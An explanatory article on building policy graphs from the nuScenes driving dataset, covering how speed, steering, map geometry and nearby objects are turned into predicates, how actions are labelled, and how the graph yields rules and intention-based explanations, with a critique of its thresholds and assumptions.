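# Turning driving scenes into symbolic predicates to explain autonomous-vehicle decisions

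## What is a policy graph, and why does it need a simplified driving scene?

A policy graph is a statistical summary of how a robot, a game-playing program, a car or something else behaves. Each node briefly describes a situation, such as "moving, with a pedestrian ahead". Each arrow leads from one situation to the next and is labelled with an action and the proportion of times that both the action and the next situation followed the first. Researchers build these graphs to explain machines whose inner workings are hard to understand. The method belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do.

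Autonomous vehicles are an obvious candidate for policy graphs. Much of their software consists of neural networks, whose computations nobody can follow step by step, but people still need explanations of how the vehicles behave. Montese's 2024 master's thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, mentions developers who check that the system works as intended, regulators who certify it and insurers who assess liability after an accident. A policy graph could help them only if the same situation recurs often enough for someone to count what the car did in it, and almost no situation recurs in the raw record of a drive.

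### One moment of driving

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) use nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. They want to explain the behaviour of the recording car, which they call the ego vehicle. The record contains six numbers for this car at each instant: two map coordinates, speed, acceleration, heading and steering angle. Human annotators also drew a three-dimensional box around each object of interest that the car's laser scanner or radar had picked up, and each box takes seven numbers (three for position, three for size and one for orientation). In *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) count 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles in the average annotated frame, so the boxes alone take 189 numbers. The map adds lanes, crosswalks and stop lines as polygons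 and lines.

A car travelling at 4.6 metres per second moves 2.3 metres in half a second, and most of the other numbers change too. When a car waits at a light, its own six numbers stay the same for a while, but the traffic around it keeps moving.

Rounding the measurements still leaves too many possible states. Allowing only 15 speeds, 10 accelerations, 36 headings and 20 steering angles gives 108,000 combinations, even before including position or pedestrians. The data that Montese and colleagues used has roughly 33,000 frames, so most combinations that occur would occur only once or twice. If a state occurs once, the car's action there has a frequency of 100 percent, which is useless as a prediction.

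Montese points out that a policy graph built on coordinates would work only near places the car had already visited, and two nearly identical situations a few metres apart would count as different.

### Predicates, discretisers and nodes

The solution is to discard most of the numerical detail and describe the scene with predicates, which are qualitative descriptors with a few possible values. For example, PedestrianNearby can be Yes or No, and Steering can be Forward, Left or Right. A discretiser converts the raw data for one moment into one value for every predicate. The combination of values is a discrete state, and each discrete state that occurs in the data becomes one node of the policy graph. Montese and colleagues use eleven predicates, covering the car's motion, its place on the road and what lies ahead of it.

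A moment in Boston and a moment in Singapore can now fall on the same node, which makes counting possible. But the graph permanently loses any difference between them that the chosen predicates don't capture.

Actions also have to be turned into discrete categories. nuScenes doesn't label what the driver was doing, so Montese and colleagues infer each action in the graph from thresholds on speed, acceleration and steering angle. The thesis lists ten actions: Idle, GoStraight, Gas, Brake, TurnLeft, TurnRight, and the four combinations of a turn with Gas or Brake. Some of the same measurements are also used for the predicates Velocity and Steering.

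*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a policy graph as a directed graph whose edges are triples (s, a, s'), where s is a discrete state, a is an action, and s' is the discrete state that came next. Two nodes can have several edges between them, one per action. The same action can also lead from one node to several others, since the world does not always respond in the same way. Each node stores a probability P(s), the share of time spent there, and each edge stores P(s', a|s), the probability that this action and this next state follow. The probabilities on the edges leaving a node sum to 1.

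### Estimating the graph by counting

That edge probability is the product of two others, and it pays to keep them apart. P(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. It describes the policy, the habits of whoever or whatever is driving. P(s'|a,s) is the probability that state s' follows once action a has been taken in s, and it describes how the surroundings respond. Counting gives an estimate of each:

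P(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

P(s'|a,s) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

Here N(s) is the number of steps that start in state s, including those that end in s. N(s,a) is the number of those steps in which the car takes action a, and N(s,a,s') is the number in which it takes action a and ends up in state s'.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take two predicates only, PedestrianNearby and a version of Velocity cut down to Moving and Stopped, and suppose a log of forty steps contains three discrete states:

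- **Clear**: Velocity = Moving, PedestrianNearby = No
- **Approach**: Velocity = Moving, PedestrianNearby = Yes
- **Waiting**: Velocity = Stopped, PedestrianNearby = Yes

| State s (times left) | Action a (count) | P(a\|s) | Next state s' (count) | P(s'\|a,s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (20) | GoStraight (16) | 0.80 | Clear (12), Approach (4) | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Clear (20) | Gas (4) | 0.20 | Clear (4) | 1.00 |
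| Approach (10) | Brake (8) | 0.80 | Waiting (4), Approach (2), Clear (2) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Approach (10) | GoStraight (2) | 0.20 | Approach (1), Clear (1) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Waiting (10) | Idle (6) | 0.60 | Waiting (6) | 1.00 |
| Waiting (10) | Gas (4) | 0.40 | Clear (2), Approach (2) | 0.50, 0.50 |

This car brakes eight times out of ten when a pedestrian is ahead, and half of those braking steps end in a standstill. The edge from Approach to Waiting therefore has probability 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which matches a direct count of four times out of ten.

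The 0.75 in the first row is more reliable than the two values of 0.50 after GoStraight in Approach, because it rests on sixteen observations and they rest on one each. The next drive could easily change those two values. Every extra predicate splits the nodes further and leaves fewer observations in each. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, note that the problem is worst in critical states, which are often rare and are also the ones people most want explained.

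The table above is a stochastic policy graph, the kind Montese builds, which keeps every action that occurred. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also describe a greedy version, which keeps only the most probable action at each node. The greedy version is easier to read, but here it would omit the two times the car kept driving towards a pedestrian, which a safety investigator would probably examine first.

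A policy graph assumes that the present discrete state is enough to predict what happens next. In the example, a car that stopped half a second ago and one that has been waiting for ten seconds are at the same node, with the same 0.40 probability of pulling away, although a real driver would presumably grow impatient. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions also depend on earlier states, and that this makes the two distributions harder to learn.

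### Explaining from the outside

The counting does not require access to the car's software. Policy graphs are post-hoc, which means they are used to analyse existing behaviour rather than to build a system that is readable from the start. They are also model-agnostic, which means they work for any kind of decision-maker, so the analyst does not need the program, its design criteria or its reward function (the score that some systems learn to maximise). An outside auditor with a log of states and actions could build one without any other cooperation from the manufacturer.

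The same property limits what the graph can establish. It contains regularities in behaviour, and different inner mechanisms can produce the same regularity. For instance, if pedestrians and crosswalks nearly always appear together in the data, we cannot tell from the counts alone which of them the car brakes for.

The idea came from robotics. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its own control policy and answer questions from human co-workers. The algorithms worked with several types of controller, from conditional rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. Researchers in Barcelona then applied the approach to game-playing agents, beginning with Cartpole, a simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Domènech i Vila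 and colleagues report that an agent choosing its moves from the policy graph succeeded in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the original network, although an unusual number of its runs ended between steps 25 and 50, which they attribute to the simplified states. They next tried Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where ten predicates gave 37,324,800 potential states, far too many for the graph to cover. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added desires and intentions in 2024. Montese applied the method to driving in a thesis the same year, and Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues (2025) presented a conference version, *Intention-aware policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving*, at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in June 2025.

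### The nuScenes recordings

The driving work uses a single dataset, nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy (later renamed Motional) recorded with two Renault Zoe electric cars in Boston and three districts of Singapore. The company's staff selected 1,000 scenes of twenty seconds each from about fifteen hours of driving. Annotators labelled the objects in two frames per second, using 23 categories.

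Montese could use 830 of the 1,000 scenes. The publishers hold back the annotations for 150 scenes for a public competition, 15 scenes had no data from the car's internal network (the source of the steering angle), and 5 had faulty position measurements. At about 40 frames per scene, the 830 scenes contain a little over 33,000 frames, or roughly four and a half hours of driving.

Caesar and colleagues picked interesting scenes for the dataset by hand, including ones with dense traffic, construction sites, jaywalkers, turns and stops, and rare objects such as ambulances. Most of the data comes from intersections. P(s) is therefore the share of time a situation takes up in this curated collection, not in ordinary driving. P(a|s) should be less affected, though choosing scenes for their manoeuvres must distort it somewhat too.

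The second is the map, which is static. It gives the location and orientation of traffic lights but not their colour, so a discretiser that relies on it cannot tell a red light from a green one. However, *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension called OpenLane-V2 whose annotators did record the status of traffic lights.

The driving scenes come from both Boston, where cars drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. A left turn therefore crosses oncoming traffic in Boston but not in Singapore, and none of the eleven predicates records which side of the road applies.

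### Who was driving

People drove the cars that recorded nuScenes, although the cars could drive themselves. *nuScenes Revisited*, by Fong and colleagues, states that they were "driven non-autonomously by expert drivers". There is little reason to doubt this, since Holger Caesar, the lead author of the original dataset paper, also co-wrote *nuScenes Revisited*. Montese and colleagues nevertheless present their results as explanations of an autonomous vehicle, and describe nuScenes as scenes captured from one. The dataset's own publications encourage that reading. Caesar and colleagues refer to an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, and the abstract of *nuScenes Revisited* says a "fully autonomous vehicle" collected the data, but both phrases describe the equipment.

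The P(a|s) in these graphs is therefore a human policy, averaged over more than one driver. None of the decisions in the data came from the opaque neural network that motivates the work. A statement from the graph about what "the vehicle" tends to do near a crosswalk describes professional drivers in an instrumented car. The wording of Montese's thesis partly reflects this, as it moves between "the agent", "the vehicle" and "driver intentions".

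The method is model-agnostic, so it would run in the same way on a log of software driving. The nuScenes work shows that one can build a policy graph from real city traffic and draw readable statements from it, but it provides no evidence about how any autonomous system behaves. The record also differs from what the driver could perceive. Annotators produced the boxes afterwards from laser, radar and camera data. A person at the wheel may have reacted to a glance or a gesture that no box contains, and driving software would have had only its own, less accurate detections.

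The graphs also have a more direct use for autonomous driving. Fong and colleagues report that nuScenes has become a default dataset for testing planners, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. These tests compare the planned path with the human driver's recorded path. A policy graph of the human drivers describes the behaviour the planners have to match.

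## How are speed, position and map geometry turned into predicates?

Montese's discretiser consists of hand-written rules, most of which compare a number with a fixed cut point. Montese and colleagues list the predicates and their possible values in the 2025 paper, but nearly all the formulas and cut points are in Montese's thesis.

### Speed and steering

Velocity has four values: Stopped (up to 0.2 metres per second), Low (up to 4.1), Medium (up to 8.3) and High (above 8.3). The last two thresholds are about 15 and 30 kilometres per hour, so a car at 31 km/h has the same value as one at 60. This seemingly coarse division is more reasonable for nuScenes because the dataset consists of slow city driving. Caesar and colleagues chose its scenes from fifteen hours of recordings covering 242 kilometres, an average of 16 km/h.

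Steering is classified as Forward, Left or Right, with thresholds at 0.3 radians on either side of straight ahead. Montese first tried to derive it from the yaw angle, the direction the car's body points, but in some scenes the yaw values did not match what the car was doing. Montese instead uses the steering angle from the car's internal network. These readings are not recorded at the same moments as the annotated frames, so Montese pairs each frame with the reading closest in time.

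The thresholds for both predicates come from DriveLM-nuScenes, a collection of questions and answers about nuScenes images. Its labels, mostly written by hand, describe the car's speed and steering direction. Montese plotted the measured speeds and angles for each label and set the thresholds using the first and third quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the values. The bands for Stopped and Forward are wider to allow for sensor noise. Words like "Low" therefore have some basis in human judgement, but it is loose because a threshold at a label's quartile leaves a quarter of the frames with that label on the wrong side.

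The steering threshold is also much smaller than it looks. *DataS^3* (2025), a study of how to select training data, gives the range of the same signal as −7.7 to 6.3 radians. An angle of 7.7 radians is 441 degrees, more than a full turn, so the signal must be the angle of the steering wheel and not of the road wheels. The threshold of 0.3 radians is then 17 degrees of steering wheel, and how far that turns the road wheels depends on the car. Pedro, in *dwEgomotion_addOdometry steering angle value*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum, quotes sample code that divides the steering-wheel angle by 14.8 for a different vehicle. With a similar ratio, the road wheels of the nuScenes car would be 1.2 degrees off straight. A car with a wheelbase of 2.6 metres would then follow a circle with a radius of about 130 metres, and at 4.6 metres per second its heading would change by one degree between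 frames. Left and Right therefore include gentle bends, lane changes and small corrections as well as turns at corners.

*DataS^3* drops all samples below 1 metre per second to keep the images and steering angles consistent. Montese keeps them, so a car stopped at a light with its steering wheel turned left still has Steering = Left.

### Position on the road

Montese uses the map coordinates to look up three predicates in the map, LanePosition, BlockProgress and NextIntersection, and then discards the coordinates. Making the coordinates themselves a predicate would tie the graph to places the car had already visited and produce a very large state space.

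LanePosition describes where the car is across the road and which way it points. The discretiser first draws a rectangle with the car's approximate dimensions at its position and heading. If the rectangle touches any lane divider or road divider, the value is Centre. Otherwise, the discretiser finds the lane the car is in, or the closest lane within two metres, and takes the point on that lane's centreline nearest to the car. The centreline's direction at that point gives a unit vector u, and the car's heading ψ gives another, h = (cos ψ, sin ψ). Their dot product u · h is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the car points along the lane, 0 if it is at a right angle to the lane and −1 if it faces the wrong way. A value above 0.3 means Aligned, below −0.3 means Opposite, and anything in between means None. A car outside the drivable area also gets None.

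The cosine threshold of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 72.5 degrees, so a car pointing 72 degrees away from its lane's direction still counts as Aligned. This hardly matters in an ordinary lane, because the test only has to distinguish driving with the traffic from driving against it. A moving car at such an angle would reach a divider almost at once and change to Centre, and real lane changes involve much smaller angles. The test is weaker in intersections, which have no lanes of their own. There the rule uses the closest lane, which Montese concedes may be irrelevant. A car halfway through a left turn could be Aligned, None or Opposite, depending on which lane's centreline is nearest.

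The divider test depends on the map. Fong and colleagues report that their map checks tolerated an error of only one pixel, or 10 centimetres. Such small errors should rarely change the predicate's value, because the nuScenes car is 1.73 metres wide and has almost 90 centimetres on each side in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. Missing lines are a bigger problem. In one scene that Montese and colleagues examined, the map lacked a stretch of divider present on the real road, and LanePosition was wrong for the first part of a lane change.

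BlockProgress measures progress along the lane. The discretiser divides the lane into three equal parts, Start, Middle and End, and uses Intersection for a car inside a junction and None for one outside the drivable area. The length of each part therefore varies with the length of the lane. End covers the last 10 metres of a 30-metre lane and the last 50 metres of a 150-metre one. At 8.3 metres per second, a car entering End has just over a second left in the shorter lane and six seconds in the longer one, and cars in these two situations presumably behave differently.

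### The next intersection

NextIntersection can be Left, Right, Straight or None. nuScenes has no label for it, so Montese infers it from the path the car later took.

The rule uses four recorded positions: the last one before the intersection, the first one inside it, the last one inside it and the first one after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives a vector v_pre, the direction in which the car entered. Subtracting the third from the fourth gives v_post, the direction in which it left. The angle θ between them follows from

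cos θ = (v_pre · v_post) / (|v_pre| |v_post|)

If θ is below 20 degrees, the value is Straight. Otherwise, it is Left if the cross product v_pre × v_post is positive and Right if it is negative. The discretiser then copies the value back into the earlier frames, when the car was still approaching.

The 20-degree threshold seems reasonable for ordinary crossroads, though following a road that bends by more than that through a junction would count as a turn. The vectors are less reliable, because each covers only half a second of movement. A car that creeps into the intersection at 0.2 metres per second moves 10 centimetres between frames, so a sideways position error of 4 centimetres would change its measured direction by 22 degrees, enough to turn Straight into a turn label.

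A more serious difficulty is that NextIntersection contains information from the future. Unlike every other predicate, which describes the present moment, it describes what the car did several seconds later. The graph then uses it to predict and explain what the car does. Montese and colleagues measure how reliably the car turns left in situations they select partly by NextIntersection = Left, so some of the agreement they find must come from how the predicate is defined. In the thesis, Montese also uses this future information deliberately when analysing cars that wait at a stop sign, requiring a value other than None to exclude cars that were still waiting when the recording ended.

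There is still a case for the predicate, because drivers usually know where they are going, and someone about to turn left behaves differently from someone about to drive straight on. A state without route information would group the two together. If a log contained the vehicle's planned route, that would supply the same information without looking ahead in the log. A policy graph running in a moving car would need the planned route, because the car has not yet driven its future path.

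The recordings also end after twenty seconds, so NextIntersection = None near the end of a scene may only mean that the recording stopped before the car reached a junction. A car ten metres from a junction when the scene stops has the same value as a car on a long road without junctions.

### Crosswalks, stop areas and traffic lights

For fixed road elements, the discretiser places a rectangle 10 metres wide and 12 metres long in front of the car, aligned with its heading. Montese chose the width so that the rectangle also covers neighbouring lanes and the roadside.

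CrosswalkNearby is Yes if the rectangle overlaps any crosswalk polygon or a marked area where turning cars have to wait for pedestrians on a crosswalk. The rule has no direction test, so a car driving straight past a side street gets Yes if the crosswalk over that street lies within five metres of the car's path.

StopAreaNearby can be Stop, Yield, TurnStop (a place where turning cars must let oncoming traffic pass) or None. The map stores stop areas without an orientation, and one meant for the opposite direction could easily fall inside the rectangle. Montese therefore also requires the area to belong to the car's road block, which is a group of adjacent lanes that run in one direction. Inside a junction the car has no road block, so the rule accepts any stop area in the rectangle, possibly including one for the cross street.

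TrafficLightNearby requires a light that faces the car. The map represents each light as a short line, which gives its position and direction. The discretiser takes the dot product of that direction with the car's heading and accepts the light if the result is −0.1 or less. A light aimed straight at the car gives −1. A light facing the cross street at a right-angled junction gives 0, so the rule excludes it. However, the threshold corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, so the rule would accept the cross-street light if the car turned six degrees towards it or if the streets met at 80 degrees.

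Traffic lights often hang on the far side of the junction, well outside the rectangle, so Montese also accepts a stop line inside the rectangle if its light faces the car. This addition is sensible, especially since the recorded positions of the lights are doubtful. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) judges them insufficiently accurate and takes its traffic-light annotations from OpenLane-V2 instead. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, also notes faulty poses (positions and orientations) of traffic lights and of the ego vehicle in several scenes. Using the stop line helps when a light's recorded position is wrong, but not when its recorded orientation is wrong.

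### Pedestrians, two-wheelers and other objects

The three remaining predicates describe things that are not on the map. PedestrianNearby covers every human category in the annotations, including police officers and construction workers. TwoWheelNearby covers bicycles, motorcycles and similar vehicles with a rider, which appear in only about 5 percent of frames. ObjectsNearby covers most other possible obstacles. All three use only the front camera, because covering the other five would have required more predicates than the data could support.

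Montese's first version returned Yes if any object appeared in the front camera's picture. This counted parked cars and distant traffic as obstacles, so the car seemed to face obstacles much of the time and hardly ever steer around them. Montese then added a distance limit of 12 metres, measured from the centre of the car to the nearest corner of the object's box. For lorries, this works better than measuring to the object's centre, but it can miss a long vehicle standing across the road. If an 18-metre articulated bus stands across the road eight metres ahead, its nearest corners are 12.04 metres away, so the rule misses it.

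The thesis also keeps only objects that are more than 60 percent visible in the combined view of the six cameras. The 2025 paper mentions this condition only for ObjectsNearby, and adds that pedestrians and two-wheelers must be within the drivable area, so someone waiting at the kerb doesn't count. ObjectsNearby now includes four-wheeled vehicles that are not parked, debris, traffic cones and things that people push or pull, such as rubbish bins. It leaves out barriers, although they are the third most common category in nuScenes, with 152,087 boxes.

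The visibility filter is hard to defend for pedestrians because it removes from the scene people a careful driver would slow down for, such as someone half hidden behind a van. Montese suggests trying lower thresholds for vulnerable road users in future work.

The camera's angle of view also affects whether a pedestrian is detected. Fong and colleagues give it as 70 degrees, or 35 to each side. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb three metres ahead of the camera and three metres to the side is at 45 degrees, which is outside the picture, so PedestrianNearby is No. If the camera were ten metres further back, the same person would be well inside the picture.

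### How much warning twelve metres gives

At 8.3 metres per second, the lower edge of High, a car covers 12 metres in about 1.4 seconds. But Montese measures from the centre of the car, which is 4.08 metres long, so the front bumper is only 10 metres, or 1.2 seconds, from the object. If the driver needs one second to react, 1.7 metres remain for braking, which is too short a distance for any car to stop from that speed. Even with no delay, stopping within 10 metres would take a firm deceleration of about 3.5 metres per second squared.

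Competent drivers therefore have to start braking before the pedestrian comes within 12 metres. The graph records this braking in states with PedestrianNearby = No, where nothing explains it. The 12-metre limit works better in slower traffic. A car takes 2.7 seconds to cover that distance at the recordings' average speed of about 4.5 metres per second, but less than one second at 50 km/h.

The same applies to the 12-metre rectangle. At 8.3 metres per second, the car moves just over four metres between frames, so a crosswalk is in the rectangle for about three frames before the car reaches it.

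The distance limit may also have changed between the thesis and the paper. In HPAI-BSC's *ipg4av*, the project's public code repository, users set the limit through a parameter called alpha, and the example command for reproducing the results uses 18 metres. Montese and colleagues give no distance in the 2025 paper, but their eleven predicates with four speed levels match the discretiser that Montese calls D1b, and the repository's ready-made graph for D1b also uses 18 metres. The paper's figures for pedestrians and objects therefore probably use an 18-metre limit and those in the thesis a 12-metre one, which makes them hard to compare directly. At 8.3 metres per second, 18 metres gives a driver 2.2 seconds, which is a clear improvement but still short for one who brakes gently.

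### Labelling the actions

Montese labels the action between one frame and the next from the speed, acceleration and steering angle in the later frame. The speed cut is again 0.2 metres per second and the steering cut 0.3 radians. For acceleration the cut is 0.3 metres per second squared. Applied in the order that the thesis gives, the rules produce these labels:

| Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Wheel straight | Wheel left | Wheel right |
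|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | between −0.3 and 0.3 | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| above 0.2 | 0.3 or more | Gas | GasTurnLeft | GasTurnRight |
| above 0.2 | −0.3 or less | Brake | BrakeTurnLeft | BrakeTurnRight |
| above 0.2 | between −0.3 and 0.3 | GoStraight | TurnLeft | TurnRight |
| 0.2 or less | outside −0.3 to 0.3 | GoStraight | TurnLeft | TurnRight |

The last row looks like an oversight. A car that has just come to rest, but whose measured deceleration is still 0.5 metres per second squared, fails the test for Idle because of its acceleration and the test for Brake because of its speed, so it is labelled GoStraight. The rules therefore count some moments when a car stops for a pedestrian or a red light as driving on.

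Gas and Brake also include slight changes in speed. Montese took the acceleration thresholds from the quartiles of the data, so about a quarter of all frames lie at or above 0.3 and another quarter at or below −0.3, however gently people drove. Over half a second, an acceleration of 0.3 changes the speed by about half a kilometre per hour, which few passengers would notice. In an electric car, easing off the accelerator is probably enough to count as Brake, even if the driver doesn't touch the brake pedal. Montese proposes separating sharp from slight acceleration and turning as a possible improvement.

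The turning part of an action and the Steering predicate are both computed from the steering angle, using the same threshold. If the angle in the next frame is 0.35 radians, the action is a left turn and the next state has Steering = Left. Except when the car is idle, the action therefore determines the next value of Steering. This makes part of P(s'|a,s), which is supposed to describe how the surroundings respond to an action, true by definition.

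The state includes the current steering angle, and the action includes the steering angle half a second later. A steering wheel rarely goes from well left to straight in that time, so Steering = Left predicts a left turn very well. But it explains the turn poorly, since "the car turned left because it was steering left" describes a movement that had already begun.

Montese's printed rules are also inconsistent about the sign of the steering angle, with positive meaning left for actions but right for the state. *DataS^3* treats positive angles as left turns, so the rule for actions is the correct one for nuScenes. The mistake is probably only in the thesis's table for the state, not in the code. In the example plans that Montese and colleagues print, GasTurnRight always leads to Steering = Right, but with the mistake in the code it would always lead to Steering = Left.

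### One frame from numbers to state

Suppose a car is driving along a straight lane, 150 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, that ends at an intersection. Let x be the distance along the lane and y the distance to the left of its centreline. The car's centre is at x = 135 and y = 0.2. The car points 0.05 radians to the left of the lane's direction, its speed is 4.6 metres per second and its steering angle is 0.12 radians. There is a stop line at x = 144, and its traffic light hangs beyond the intersection. A crosswalk begins at x = 145. A pedestrian is on the crosswalk, a parked car is six metres away, and a moving car is 16 metres ahead. In this example, the search rectangle begins at the car's centre.

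| Predicate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 4.6 is between 4.1 and 8.3 | Medium |
| Steering | 0.12 is within 0.3 of zero | Forward |
| LanePosition | Nearest divider 0.58 m from the car; u · h = cos 0.05 = 0.999 | Aligned |
| BlockProgress | 135 / 150 = 0.90, in the last third | End |
| NextIntersection | v_pre = (2.0, 0.2), v_post = (0.1, 2.2); θ = 82°, cross product 4.38 | Left |
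| StopAreaNearby | No stop sign, yield sign or turning area in the rectangle | None |
| CrosswalkNearby | Rectangle reaches x = 147, crosswalk begins at 145 | Yes |
| TrafficLightNearby | Stop line at 144 in the rectangle; dot product for its light −0.999 | Yes |
| PedestrianNearby | 10 m ahead and 3.8 m to the left, so 10.7 m away; on the road, 85% visible | Yes |
| TwoWheelNearby | None in view | No |
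| ObjectsNearby | Parked car ignored; moving car beyond 12 m | No |

These eleven values make up the discrete state. In the next frame the speed is 3.9, the acceleration −1.4 and the steering angle 0.35, so the action is BrakeTurnLeft. The next state has Velocity = Low and Steering = Left, with the other values unchanged. The car is still in its straight lane, about 13 metres before the intersection, and the driver has turned the steering wheel by 20 degrees.

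The state includes none of the distances. A car moving at 8.2 metres per second with a child three metres in front of its bumper could map to the same node as the first car, and the graph would count both cars' actions together.

Small changes could also have sent the frame to a different node. With the repository's 18-metre limit, the car ahead would make ObjectsNearby Yes. If the recording had stopped two seconds later, before the turn, NextIntersection would be None.

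### Values that flicker

A fixed threshold can give nearly identical speeds different values, while 4.2 and 8.2 metres per second both count as Medium. If the car's speed is 4.0, 4.2 and 4.0 metres per second in three successive frames, the predicate goes from Low to Medium and back. A change in one predicate is enough to move the car to a different node, so the car switches nodes twice although its driving has barely changed. Every predicate with a threshold has this problem, including those with only Yes and No values. A pedestrian 12 metres away can drop in and out of range, and one who passes behind a lamp post can briefly fall below the 60 percent visibility threshold.

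Steering is probably the worst affected because its threshold is so small. Montese and colleagues give a six-step sequence from the graph by which a car could return to normal lane keeping after another driver cuts in. The sequence lasts three seconds, and steering changes four times, from Forward to Right, back to Forward, to Right again and back to Forward. A driver might make such corrections but wouldn't plan them as separate manoeuvres.

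Engineers often reduce spurious transitions with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for rising and falling values. For example, velocity could change to Medium only above 4.3 metres per second and return to Low only below 3.9. Montese's rules don't use hysteresis. Adding it would remove many spurious transitions, but the value at 4.1 metres per second would then depend on the car's earlier speed, so the same measurements could lead to two different nodes.

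## How does the graph produce a rule or a reason in words?

Once every frame belongs to a node, a program can turn the graph into sentences. Some are rules that give the conditions for an action, such as "I brake when a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead". Others give a purpose, such as "I am braking to let a pedestrian cross". The program can write a rule using only how often the car takes each action in each node. To give a purpose, it also needs the transitions between nodes, and a person has to suggest what the car might be trying to do.

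### Rules

The algorithms for producing rules come from Hayes and Shah, whose robots answered three types of question. A person could ask when a robot takes an action ("When do you do a?"), what it will do in a described situation ("What will you do when X?"), or why it did something other than what the person expected. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues repeat one answer to the first type, in which a robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. They word the third type as "Why did you do a in state s?", while in Montese's version the person asks why the agent did not perform some other action.

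An invented log of 400 steps, in which the car is always moving, illustrates how the graph produces its answers. The log uses three predicates with two values each, so there are eight possible states.

| PedestrianNearby | CrosswalkNearby | ObjectsNearby | Steps | Braking steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10 | 4 | 40% |
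| Yes | No | No | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| No | Yes | No | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| No | No | Yes | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| No | No | No | 226 | 38 | 17% |

To answer "When do you brake?", the program collects the states in which the car usually brakes, which are the top two rows. Together they give "when a pedestrian, a crosswalk and another object are ahead, or when a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead but no other object is". These two descriptions differ only in ObjectsNearby, and the car brakes either way, so the program can drop that predicate. It keeps merging descriptions that differ in one predicate until no more will merge. This is called Boolean minimisation, finding the shortest logical expression that covers the right states. A sentence template then turns the result into "I brake when a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead".

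The sentence is shorter than the table but leaves out the frequencies. The car braked in 27 of the 32 steps that fit the rule, so "when" means about 84 percent of the time. The rule covers only 27 of the log's 100 braking steps, and the other 73 are spread over states in which the car usually did something else.

The program answers the other questions from the same table. For "What will you do when a pedestrian is ahead?", it combines the four rows with a pedestrian and finds that the car brakes in 36 of 56 steps. If someone asks why the car did not brake for a pedestrian with no crosswalk or other object ahead, the program looks for the most similar state in which the car usually brakes. Hayes and Shah measure similarity by counting the predicates that differ. The second row differs only in CrosswalkNearby, so the answer is "because no crosswalk was ahead". This answer is based only on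 frequencies, so the missing crosswalk may not be the cause.

### Combinations that never occurred

Without the first row, the log has no case where a pedestrian, a crosswalk and another object appear together, and only one state in which the car usually brakes. The strict rule is then "I brake when a pedestrian and a crosswalk are ahead and no other object is". However, minimisation programs can treat a combination without data as a "don't care", which they include or leave out, whichever gives the shorter rule. Including the missing row lets the program drop ObjectsNearby again, which produces exactly the same rule as the full table, although no observation now supports it when other objects are present.

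If the log also contained no pedestrians away from crosswalks, every combination with a pedestrian would either be a braking state or be missing from the log. The shortest rule would then be "I brake when a pedestrian is ahead". This rule would also cover people who cross between junctions, although the log would have no examples of them. In the full table, the car met such pedestrians in 24 steps and braked in only 9.

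Montese's eleven predicates allow more combinations than there are frames, so most combinations have no data. Some of these gaps are harmless because the combination is impossible. For example, Boolean minimisation needs yes-or-no statements, so Velocity has to be split into several, and it cannot be both Low and High. Among the combinations without data, an analyst could let the program use only the impossible ones to simplify the rules. The rules would be longer than if it used all of them, but they would describe only situations that occurred.

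### Desires

Even an accurate rule does not explain the purpose of an action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a cook who puts a pot on the hob. A full pot of water and a free hob may predict the action well, but a cook asked why would normally answer "because I want to make pasta". They cite the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that such reasons make up about three quarters of people's explanations of intentional behaviour.

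A policy graph contains no goals, so the person who wants the explanation proposes some and checks them against the data. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the method, defines a desire d as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of discrete states and a_d is the action the agent supposedly wants to perform there. Montese and colleagues use a set of actions, A_d, instead of a single action, because a driver can yield in more than one way. For their crosswalk desire, S_d contains every state in which the car is moving with a crosswalk and at least one pedestrian ahead, and A_d contains the braking and stopping actions.

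Two probabilities give a first check. The first, P(s ∈ S_d), is the share of time in which the car could fulfil the desire immediately. The second, P(A_d | s ∈ S_d), is how often it does so when it can. In the invented log, the first is 32/400, or 8 percent, and the second is 27/32, or 84 percent. The second is also the reliability of the braking rule, because the rule and the desire here describe the same states and action.

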